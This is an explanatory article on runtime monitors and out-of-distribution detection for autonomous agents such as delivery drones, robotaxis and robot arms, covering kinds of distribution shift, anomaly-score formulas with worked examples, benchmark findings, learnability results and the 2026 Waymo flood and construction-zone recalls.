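# Background monitoring and anomaly detection for autonomous agents under distribution shift

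## What an agent's monitor watches, and what counts as a shift

An autonomous agent is a system that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone, a warehouse robot or a program that operates other software on a person's behalf. Most agents use neural networks to turn camera images or text into something the rest of the system can use. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing out rules. No set of examples covers every condition an agent will meet, and a network often gives wrong answers with high confidence on inputs unlike its training examples.

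A runtime monitor runs beside the agent and judges whether it is still reliable. Engineers monitored machines long before machine learning. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of an industrial robot platform that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to whatever a laser senses ahead. No comparable rule exists for the pixels of a camera image, so monitors for learned perception mostly compare current data with nominal data, meaning observations recorded while the agent was working reliably. The comparison has to continue through long periods when nothing is wrong. It uses computation, adds delay and eventually needs a person's attention, and a designer has to decide how much of each to allow in order to be ready when conditions change.

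### Where a monitor can read

Most agents repeatedly observe, estimate, plan and act. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls these steps sense, understand, decide and act. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical delivery drone. Its perception system estimates where the drone is and what surrounds it, a prediction module forecasts how other things will move, a planner chooses what to do, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. The drone then observes the world from a new position, so a mistake in one pass through the loop changes the inputs to the next.

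*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they watch a network's input *x*, the internal representation *z* that the network computes from *x*, or the output *y* that it computes from *z*.

Input monitors examine the image before the network processes it. They catch obvious anomalies such as a faulty sensor or bad light, and engineers can build them independently of the network. But because they use only the image, they give the same result for two networks trained on the same data, even though those networks can fail on different images.

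Monitors of internal representations read the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Activations carry more information about how the network is processing the image, but there are so many that reading them all may be too slow for a small onboard computer. There is also no settled rule for which layer to read. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best layer and method vary by dataset.

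An output monitor checks the network's answers. It can read the network's stated confidence, which takes almost no extra computation but is unreliable when the network is overconfident. It can also check consistency over time, since a real object does not flicker in and out of successive video frames. Other output monitors run several networks, or one network several times, and measure the disagreement, which multiplies the computation. After the drone has acted, the monitor can compare the drone's actual motion with the motion its model predicted. A second sensor provides another check, though mainly on geometry. For example, a laser scanner can detect something solid where the network reported open road, but it is little help in telling one kind of object from another.

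Aviation regulators divide monitoring in nearly the same way. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists the input, the output and the "situation representation" as targets for monitoring. The paper says a monitor for the situation representation is still missing, which is true only in a narrow sense. Seven of the sixteen methods that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate read activations, but they mostly compare the activations with the patterns usual in training. The landing-system paper proposes to check for the particular features on which the network's answer depends.

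### Kinds of shift

Let *p(x, y)* be the probability that the agent receives input *x* and the right answer is *y*. It is the product of *p(x)*, how often each input occurs, and *p(y | x)*, how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. A distribution shift is any difference between the *p(x, y)* that the training data came from and the one the agent now encounters.

In a covariate shift, *p(x)* changes and *p(y | x)* stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The images are darker, but the correct label for a tree is the same. In a concept shift, *p(y | x)* changes. As the drone's actuators wear, the same command in the same state produces a different motion, so a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes wrong even on inputs that look ordinary. If *p(x)* has not changed, a monitor cannot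 detect the shift from inputs alone and must also observe outcomes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the usual tools, anomaly detection and estimates of a network's uncertainty, generally apply only to covariate shifts.

There is also label shift, in which the proportions of correct answers change, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. Researchers use other terms less consistently. Hodge and colleagues group label shift and concept shift under "semantic shift", while Ferreira and colleagues use that phrase for familiar things with unfamiliar attributes, such as people in winter coats when the detector was trained in summer.

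Hodge and colleagues list several causes of shift, including faults in hardware and software, weather beyond what the designers anticipated, use outside the intended domain, and sampling bias in the training data. Sampling bias is easy to overlook because it can matter even if nothing in the world changes. The gap between the training data and real conditions exists from the first day of service, so a monitor that only looks for changes since deployment will miss it.

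Shifts also differ in how they unfold. One drone could meet all of these:

| Course over time | Example from the delivery drone | What the monitor has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden lasting change | The drone enters service in a new country, with different streets and traffic | The flights since the move with those before it |
| Brief event | A bird of an unfamiliar breed crosses the camera's view | A few frames with normal frames |
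| Gradual drift | Actuators wear over months | Recent weeks with a fixed early record |
| Recurring change | Darkness falls every evening | Tonight with earlier nights, as well as with the day |

A monitor tuned to one row can be useless for another. If it compares each frame with the previous minute, it will detect the bird but never the wear. If it treats only daytime images as normal, it will raise an alarm every evening until somebody turns it off. Sinha and colleagues describe the practical problem as telling sporadic errors, which may be tolerable, from consistent ones, and knowing how many missed detections in a row will cause a failure.

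They also point out that a naive statistical test would report a shift even during normal operation. Engineers usually train a perception network on shuffled images from many trips and many kinds of weather. A vehicle on a single trip will probably encounter only one kind of weather, so the images from an hour of driving vary less than the training data.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, harmful

Three judgements are easy to confuse: that an input is unfamiliar, that the agent will fail on it, and that harm will follow. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the nominal or training data, and much of the research on monitors concerns detecting such inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong goal. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and the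 perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs outside that scope. Because the scope depends on the model, retraining the network can change the perfect monitor even if the training data stay the same.

Unfamiliarity has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard image classifier's test images in steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Whether the images at the first step count as out-of-distribution is a judgment call. They are visibly altered, but the classifier still gets 80% of them right, so a monitor that rejects them all discards mostly correct answers. Letting wrong answers through is more dangerous, and a monitor that checks only for familiarity will do this when the network misclassifies images that closely resemble its training data.

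Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) show in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* how much the judgements can differ. They trained a small network to find the runway in synthetic images of landing approaches, and it was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images of other runways. They then added three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach the system was designed for. The second checked whether four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, lay within their usual range. The third checked whether the values in the network's last layer before the output lay within the ranges seen for correct detections.

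The published rates imply that the network was wrong on about 22% of the images the first monitor rejected and 21% of those the second rejected, compared with 20% if images had been rejected at random. The monitor that read the network itself did better, at 38%. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct answers on 31% of all images, and the network was still wrong on nearly 18% of the images they accepted. The monitors were deliberately simple and the standard for a correct detection was strict, so these figures don't show the best possible performance, but they do show that an input can be unusual without being harder for the network.

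Familiarity checks can still be useful. When Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with strong noise, the network erred on 82% of them. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the monitor inside the network caught only about one error in seventeen, presumably because the noise had disturbed the values it reads. But in heavy fog, the image-property monitor rejected about 95% of images, although the network was still right on 71%. Guérin is an author of both papers, and the later one still includes checks on inputs, ahead of checks on the model.

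A monitor can correctly predict that an agent will make an error without predicting whether the error will cause harm. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a perception system that misses a pedestrian crossing the road with one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp. The second error may not change the vehicle's behaviour at all. Sinha and colleagues observe that, for the drone, failing to detect a distant bird matters less than failing to detect a nearby tree. Harm depends on speed, distance and how the planner responds to the mistake, none of which is in the image. Designers still tend to build monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, because training data is what they have, but the people who rely on the agent will judge the monitor by the accidents it prevents. Hodge and colleagues found that some authors treat the recall or accuracy of an OOD detector as if it measured safety.

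### Why quiet periods are the hard case

Nearly all the data a monitor processes is normal and contains little information about what failure looks like. Sinha and colleagues note that safety requirements make failures of the whole system extremely rare, even where its learned parts often err. If the drone uploaded only a short recording after each incident, it would therefore provide too few examples. It can't store everything either, so it must select what to discard before anyone knows which data matter.

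Designers usually have no examples of unsafe inputs, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so they fit the monitor to the training data alone. Guérin and colleagues adopt this setting. Labels are also scarce. For example, when a drone flies past an obstacle without incident, nobody records whether its detector found the obstacle or its route happened to miss it.

The nominal data may not be clean either. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset and found that only about 64% met the intended landing conditions. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improve when designers first remove the training examples that the network gets wrong. Anyone who treats a log as normal because no accident occurred is likely to include many silent errors.

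Each check uses processor time and energy that the agent could spend on its task. Because real events are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms, and people who receive enough of them stop responding.

### Measuring a monitor, and how its parts connect

Dario and colleagues score their monitors by safety gain (the share of images the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects), residual hazard (the share the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts), and availability cost (the share the network gets right and the monitor rejects). These measures are useful for comparing monitors, but they count images one at a time, and an agent in operation also needs measures that account for time.

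Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Mean time to false alarm is the average time a monitor runs before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The monitor inside the runway network wrongly rejected 6.6% of images. If every rejection raised an alarm and frames were independent, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds at ten frames a second.

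Monitoring overhead is the computation, energy and human attention that monitoring uses, and the latency it adds. Readiness is the ability to reach a safe state after an event begins but before harm occurs, and it depends on more than the monitor. Suppose the drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a tree 40 metres ahead that its detector has missed, and it needs 15 metres to stop. The alarm must come within 2.5 seconds. At twice the speed, with the same braking force, the drone needs 60 metres, so it can't stop in time even if the alarm is immediate.

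Each of the monitor's checks computes an anomaly score, a number that rises as an observation or an internal state looks less like nominal data. The score depends on a reference, which is a sample or model of normal behaviour. An alarm rule sets how much evidence the scores must provide to raise an alarm. Requiring more evidence makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. To find drift, the monitor compares longer stretches of data with the reference. It must update the reference carefully, because drifted data added to it will count as normal (reference contamination). A schedule sets how often each check runs, and may delay a check that needs a lot of computation until a lighter one gives reason to run it. After an alarm, the agent switches to a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour such as landing or asking a person. The longer the earlier steps take, the less time the agent has to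 do this.

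## Judging whether a single observation is unfamiliar

Most anomaly scores reuse numbers that the perception network computes anyway. Suppose a drone's network sorts each camera image *x* into one of several classes, such as tree, building or person. Its earlier layers turn the image into a feature vector *z*, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. The last layer turns *z* into one number per class, the logit *fₖ*, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

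*pₖ* = exp(*fₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*)

A monitor can compute its score *a(x)* from the probabilities, the logits, the features or the image itself. It rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold is a separate problem, but no threshold can separate familiar from unfamiliar images if the score ranks them in the wrong order. The formulas below give higher values to more unusual images, although many papers use the opposite sign.

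### Classifier confidence

The simplest score subtracts the largest class probability from one:

*a(x)* = 1 − maxₖ *pₖ*

Researchers call this method maximum softmax probability. It needs only the trained network and adds almost no computation. The energy score is just as cheap but uses the logits:

*a(x)* = −log Σₖ exp(*fₖ*)

The softmax and energy scores can disagree. Suppose one image produces logits of 10 and 5 for two classes, and another produces 5 and 0. Softmax depends only on the gap between logits, so both images get a top probability of 99.3% and the same softmax score. Their energies are about −10 and −5, so the energy score ranks the second image as more unusual because both of its logits are lower.

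Both scores measure how uncertain the network is about which label to assign. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this differs from whether the image belongs with the training data. A network that has learned only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features that set trucks apart. The opposite mistake occurs with ordinary photographs that contain several objects. The network is uncertain because more than one label is right, so the monitor flags the photograph as unfamiliar.

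Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When thresholds on the networks' confidence scores were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model that classifies pairs of sentences did worse, accepting over 92% of the examples from two other collections. The 95% setting already raises too many false alarms for most robots, since it rejects one familiar frame in twenty, or one every two seconds at ten frames a second. Allowing fewer false alarms would mean accepting even more unfamiliar inputs.

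### Distance from recorded examples

A monitor can instead measure how far the feature vector lies from those of nominal images. The Mahalanobis score needs the average feature vector *μₖ* of each class and a covariance matrix *V*, which describes how the features vary together:

*a(x)* = minₖ (*z* − *μₖ*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*z* − *μₖ*)

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count more in directions where nominal data vary little. The method treats each class as a single, roughly elliptical cloud of points, which may describe the real data poorly.

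Nearest-neighbour scores avoid that assumption by keeping the nominal vectors *zᵢ* themselves. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, the score is:

*a(x)* = 1 − maxᵢ (*z* · *zᵢ*) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*zᵢ*‖)

Suppose a network has only three features and the reference contains three nominal images, with feature vectors A = (1, 2, 2), B = (2, 1, 2) and C = (2, 2, 1). Each vector has length 3. A new image, P, has the vector (2, 3, 6), which has length 7. Its dot product with A is 2 + 6 + 12 = 20, and dividing by 3 × 7 gives a cosine similarity of 0.952. A second new image, Q, has the vector (3, 0, 0).

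| New image | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (2, 3, 6) | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.762 | 0.048 |
| Q = (3, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

For comparison, any two of the reference images have a similarity of 0.889, so each would score 0.111 against the others. P is closer to the reference than these images are to each other, while Q is three times as far from it as they are from each other.

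The example also shows two ways the method can fail. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an image with features (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) gets the same score as P although its activations are ten times weaker, as they might be in fog. If the reference accidentally included an image like Q, Q would score zero. To guard against this second failure, engineers often use the similarity to the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of the nearest. With *k* = 2, Q would still score 0.333.

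The memory and computation required depend mainly on the size of the reference set. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 features per image. Storing 100,000 such vectors takes about 0.8 gigabytes, and comparing a new image with all of them takes about 200 million multiplications, roughly a twentieth of what the network needs to process the image. A car's computer can handle this, but a small drone's may not. The Mahalanobis score needs far less memory because it requires storing only the class averages and one matrix.

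Neither distance helps if the network has not learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%. The Mahalanobis score reached only 53.7%, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

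To estimate how well the features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both kinds, an advantage no real monitor has. Even this classifier could not fully separate them on the harder test sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a curved boundary might do better than a linear one. They also found that restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed between test sets, and choosing them for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

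### Generative models

The scores so far depend on a network that engineers trained for another task. A generative model learns what nominal data look like, and it needs no labels. One type, the autoencoder, compresses an image and then rebuilds it as *x̂*. Its score is the reconstruction error:

*a(x)* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The monitor has to run a second network on every image. It can also miss an unfamiliar image that is easy to rebuild, such as a blank wall directly ahead.

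Other generative models estimate the probability density of an image, which gives the score *a(x)* = −log *p(x)*. This score measures how rare an image is under the nominal distribution. Li and colleagues point out that this is not enough for a monitor, because by Bayes' rule, how likely an image is to be out-of-distribution depends on the ratio *p(x* | OOD*)* / *p(x)*, and the model estimates only the denominator.

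In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data scores a value by its distance from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger values higher scores and reaches 92%. The perfect model does worse because it also gives high scores to low values, although the unfamiliar data lie mostly on the high side. No amount of familiar data would reveal which side the unfamiliar data lie on. Li and colleagues found the same tension in generative models trained on photographs of faces. The models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at rejecting pictures of animals and vehicles.

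Some generative models are also slow. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, may have to run many times to produce one score. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) reduced the number of runs by an order of magnitude and came close to the accuracy of the best diffusion-based detectors. It also identified shifts in robotic control tasks, so it isn't restricted to images.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

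An ensemble consists of several networks, usually trained from different random starting points on the same data. If *pₘ* is the set of class probabilities from network *m*, *p̄* is their average over *M* networks, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then the disagreement is:

*a(x)* = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*pₘ*)

Suppose one network gives probabilities of 90% and 10% to two classes, and another gives 10% and 90%. The average is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both networks had given 50% to each class, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. The formula separates an input that is ambiguous to every network from one on which the networks learned different rules.

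Five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, which makes this the most computationally demanding family of methods for an agent that must score every frame. The networks can also all give the same wrong answer, since they were trained on the same examples. Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. As training data accumulate, the networks converge on the same solution and their disagreement shrinks, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added training data. They varied only the last layer of the network, so the experiment illustrates their argument but is weaker evidence of how a full ensemble would behave.

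### How well detectors find unfamiliar objects

Benchmarks usually treat ImageNet as familiar and draw the unfamiliar images from datasets that share no classes with it. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes near-OOD sets, in which only the classes are new, from far-OOD sets, in which the images also look different in style or quality. Far-OOD images are easier to detect. In the broadest recent comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same ImageNet images but with different methods.

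The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and network explained another 21%, more than either did alone. Several detectors worked best on the standard ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics of the activations at many layers, came second and varied less. For networks trained in unusual ways, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours.

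A more accurate network isn't necessarily easier to monitor. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Above that, the correlation was negative but so weak (−0.08) that it is safer to say detection stopped improving than that it got worse. An engineer who retrains an agent's perception network should therefore test the monitor again, even if the new network makes fewer mistakes.

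These results are probably somewhat better than a designer could expect in deployment. Krumpl and colleagues tuned any adjustable detector settings on a validation set that included unfamiliar images, and a designer usually has no images that resemble the unfamiliar ones the agent will encounter.

More accurate detectors can also be too slow. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that checks an object's parts and whether they fit together. Not counting the time to encode the class names as text, the full version processes about one image a second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 10 metres between the full version's scores. A faster version processes 85 images a second and performs comparably on ImageNet, though below the full one.

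### Familiar objects in changed conditions

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar object seen in changed conditions, such as a tree in fog. *COOkeD* counts such images as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to handle them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" benchmark with the same convention. Including these images in the familiar set makes it harder to pick out new objects.

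*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the opposite position, that detectors should find changed conditions because these can make a network unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise counts corrupted and restyled versions of ImageNet pictures among the shifts to detect. A detector that rejected every foggy image would score very well under this convention and very badly under the other, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which convention was used. Krumpl and colleagues tested only unfamiliar content, so their rankings may not hold for images taken in bad weather.

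Neither convention suits an agent very well, because a network can be right on most images in changed conditions, as the runway network was in heavy fog, and still be wrong on many.

Engineers try to make a classifier's output stay the same when the lighting, position or noise changes. Li and colleagues note that the better this works, the less useful the output is for detecting those changes. A monitor for weather or camera faults should therefore use the image itself or a second sensor.

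Training can make the conflict worse. In outlier exposure, engineers train the network to be uncertain about a collection of odd images. When Li and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier, it improved detection on most tests with unfamiliar objects but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than ten percent. For a delivery drone, that loss would outweigh the gain, because the drone flies in rain much more often than it meets an entirely new kind of object.

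### Difference is not error

Guérin and colleagues' objection that a monitor should reject wrong answers, not unfamiliar inputs, applies to every score described so far. They tested how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector. For three image collections and two networks, they mixed ordinary test images with images from new classes, images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and images an attacker had altered to cause errors. Because they knew the source of each image, they could reject exactly the out-of-distribution ones.

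In most of the tests with new classes, this perfect detector still accepted more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It accepted a larger share of errors in the tests with changed conditions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors made on familiar inputs would be much larger in normal operation, where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that a network is right on 95% of familiar images and that one image in a thousand shows something from an unknown class. In a thousand images, the network will make about 50 errors on familiar content and one on unfamiliar content, so a perfect OOD detector would catch about 2% of the errors.

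Krumpl and colleagues' measurements show the same division between actual detectors. They measured how well three scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had classified correctly, and from familiar ones that it had misclassified. They also measured how well each score separated the network's wrong answers from its right ones on familiar images alone. The figures are AUROC in percent:

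| Score | Unfamiliar against correctly classified | Unfamiliar against misclassified | Wrong against right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

GRAM is the most consistent at detecting unfamiliar images, but it is no better than chance at detecting errors on familiar ones. Maximum softmax probability is much better at detecting those errors, but it cannot reliably distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A designer who compared the two only on an out-of-distribution benchmark would probably choose GRAM without discovering that it misses errors on familiar images.

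Two replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. When an object belongs to no class the network has learned, every answer the network can give is wrong, so a monitor that catches the object also catches an error. Errors on familiar images are also easier to plan for than errors on inputs that nobody anticipated, whose rate can't be measured in advance. Engineers can measure a 5% error rate on familiar images before deployment and design the planner to tolerate it, for example by requiring several frames to agree.

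Safety engineers also care about unfamiliar inputs because they approve a system for an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which it may work. Hodge and colleagues point out that the safety argument no longer holds outside this domain, even if the network happens to answer correctly. Their example is a traffic sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear too few times in the training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the training data cover, because of how engineers configured the training. An unfamiliarity score has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but little chance of flagging the third sign, because the training data cover it.

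A monitor therefore probably needs both kinds of score. Guérin and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate existing methods by the errors they catch, and to include unfamiliar images in that evaluation. They don't ask designers to abandon these methods, most of which work for either purpose without modification.

### What nominal data alone can teach

All these detectors learn from nominal data but must recognise data that differ from it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible in principle. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes arbitrarily close to the best available rule for any unfamiliar data within a stated range.

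No algorithm can reliably detect unfamiliar observations if the unfamiliar distribution could be anything. When the same image could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution, the best rule depends on how often each produces it, which the algorithm can't know because it has never seen the unfamiliar one. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even when the two distributions never overlap. A finite log always has gaps. If a drone's log contains clear days and heavy rain but no drizzle, drizzle may be a normal condition missing from the log or a new one. The log is the same in both cases, so the algorithm must produce the same rule, which will be wrong in one of them.

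For rules that a standard fully connected neural network can express, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. A more useful result is that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, which is consistent with the better scores on far-OOD benchmarks. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

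*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that this picture is too bleak. Fang and colleagues' definition requires one number of examples that is enough for every case in the range. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker standard, under which the algorithm collects examples until it has enough, without the number being known in advance. Several other cases become learnable under this standard, but lack of overlap is still insufficient, a result that disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures.

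Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution consistent with the recorded examples could have produced it. The most practical case assumes a gap wider than some distance *τ* between familiar and unfamiliar data. Under that assumption, the procedure accepts everything within *τ* of a recorded example, which is the nearest-neighbour rule. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the set of examples grows. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known size, an engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

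That number may be impractically large. If the nominal data filled a space of only ten features, each with a range ten times as wide as the gap, covering it would take billions of examples. Real data usually occupy a small part of the feature space, which reduces the number needed. But the gap may not exist. In Li and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, the features of the two animals overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks partly because benchmark data have convenient properties. The data an agent encounters in deployment may lack those properties.

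### The flooded roads of 2026

In April 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, met conditions they could not handle. On April 4, crews had to pull an unoccupied car from high water in San Antonio, Texas. On April 20, floodwater from a creek swept another one away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo then filed a voluntary recall of 3,791 vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which reported that the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads.

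That wording does not show which part of the system failed. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) states that the software recognised the hazard, but the regulator's quoted words mention only that the car slows, which it may do in heavy rain for other reasons. If the perception system did detect the water, a better anomaly score would not have helped, because the planner still kept the car moving. If it missed the water, an unfamiliarity score might have helped, but a flooded lane can look much like a wet one, and a camera cannot easily measure depth.

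In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis for a different problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs for closed ramps. The software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). This description suggests a perception failure more clearly than the one in the flood recall. But construction zones are common, so a monitor that checked only for unfamiliar scenes could easily have accepted them.

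As an interim remedy for the floods, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service, updated its vehicles' maps and, during intense rain, restricted access to areas where flash floods might occur. These measures did not depend on the car recognising water.

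## Checking that the agent's own features, plans and predictions agree

An agent's signals can contradict one another even when each looks ordinary alone. A drone's camera may show open space where its laser scanner measures a wall, or a robot arm may plan to reach left and, half a second later, plan to reach right. A monitor can use the size of the contradiction as an anomaly score, which lets it raise an alarm even when the scene looks familiar. It still needs nominal data, because healthy signals never agree exactly. Many of these checks need little computation, since the agent already produces the signals.

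### Two sensors, or a prediction and its outcome

Suppose a drone measures the distance to a wall with a stereo camera and a laser. If the measurements *d*₁ and *d*₂ have independent errors with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the score is:

*a* = |*d*₁ − *d*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

If the camera measures 12 metres with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the laser measures 9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is the difference divided by the combined standard deviation, 3 / 0.81, or about 3.7. With normally distributed errors, a healthy pair of sensors scores above 3 in about 0.27% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, that is a false alarm about every 37 seconds, so one large disagreement is weak evidence of a fault.

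When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, although adding a third allows a majority vote. Sensors can also fail together, as when a camera and a laser both miss a clean glass door. Two perception modules that use the same camera, such as an object detector and a depth network, are even less independent, because a smear on the lens affects both.

A monitor can also compare what happened with what the agent's own model predicted. If *f* predicts the next state from the current state *xₜ* and command *uₜ*, the prediction error is *e* = *xₜ₊₁* − *f*(*xₜ*, *uₜ*). The score *eᵀS*⁻¹*e* scales this error using *S*, the covariance of the errors during normal operation, as the Mahalanobis score does for features. For example, if the drone's controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for half a second, the drone's speed should rise by 1 metre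 per second. If it rises by only 0.7 and the normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is three standard deviations and the score is 3² = 9.

This check can detect worn actuators, but a headwind would cause the same error, so the score shows that the model is wrong without showing why.

Speed can be predicted with one line of physics, but predicting a camera image requires another trained network. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) describes such image predictions as computationally demanding and noisy. Foresight, a detector for long manipulation tasks cited in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), instead works with a compressed representation of the scene.

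### Whether successive plans agree

Much of the recent work on internal checks concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. VLAs fail often enough for researchers to study their failures. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks the models were trained on but only 30–60% on new ones.

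Many VLAs plan in chunks. From one set of images, the network produces *H* future actions. The robot carries out the first *R*, takes new images, and the network produces another *H*. The last *H* − *R* actions of the old chunk therefore cover the same moments as the first *H* − *R* of the new one. Seligmann and colleagues measure how well they match. For one coordinate of the gripper's position, with old planned positions *pᵢ* and new ones *qᵢ*, the score is:

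*s* = Σᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*| / (*v*(*H* − *R*))

Here *v* is the range of positions the new plan covers, with a minimum value so that a stationary arm doesn't produce huge scores. Dividing by *v* makes a given mismatch raise the score more during slow, precise movements. The monitor averages the score over three coordinates and smooths it over time by adding 90% of the previous value to 10% of the new one.

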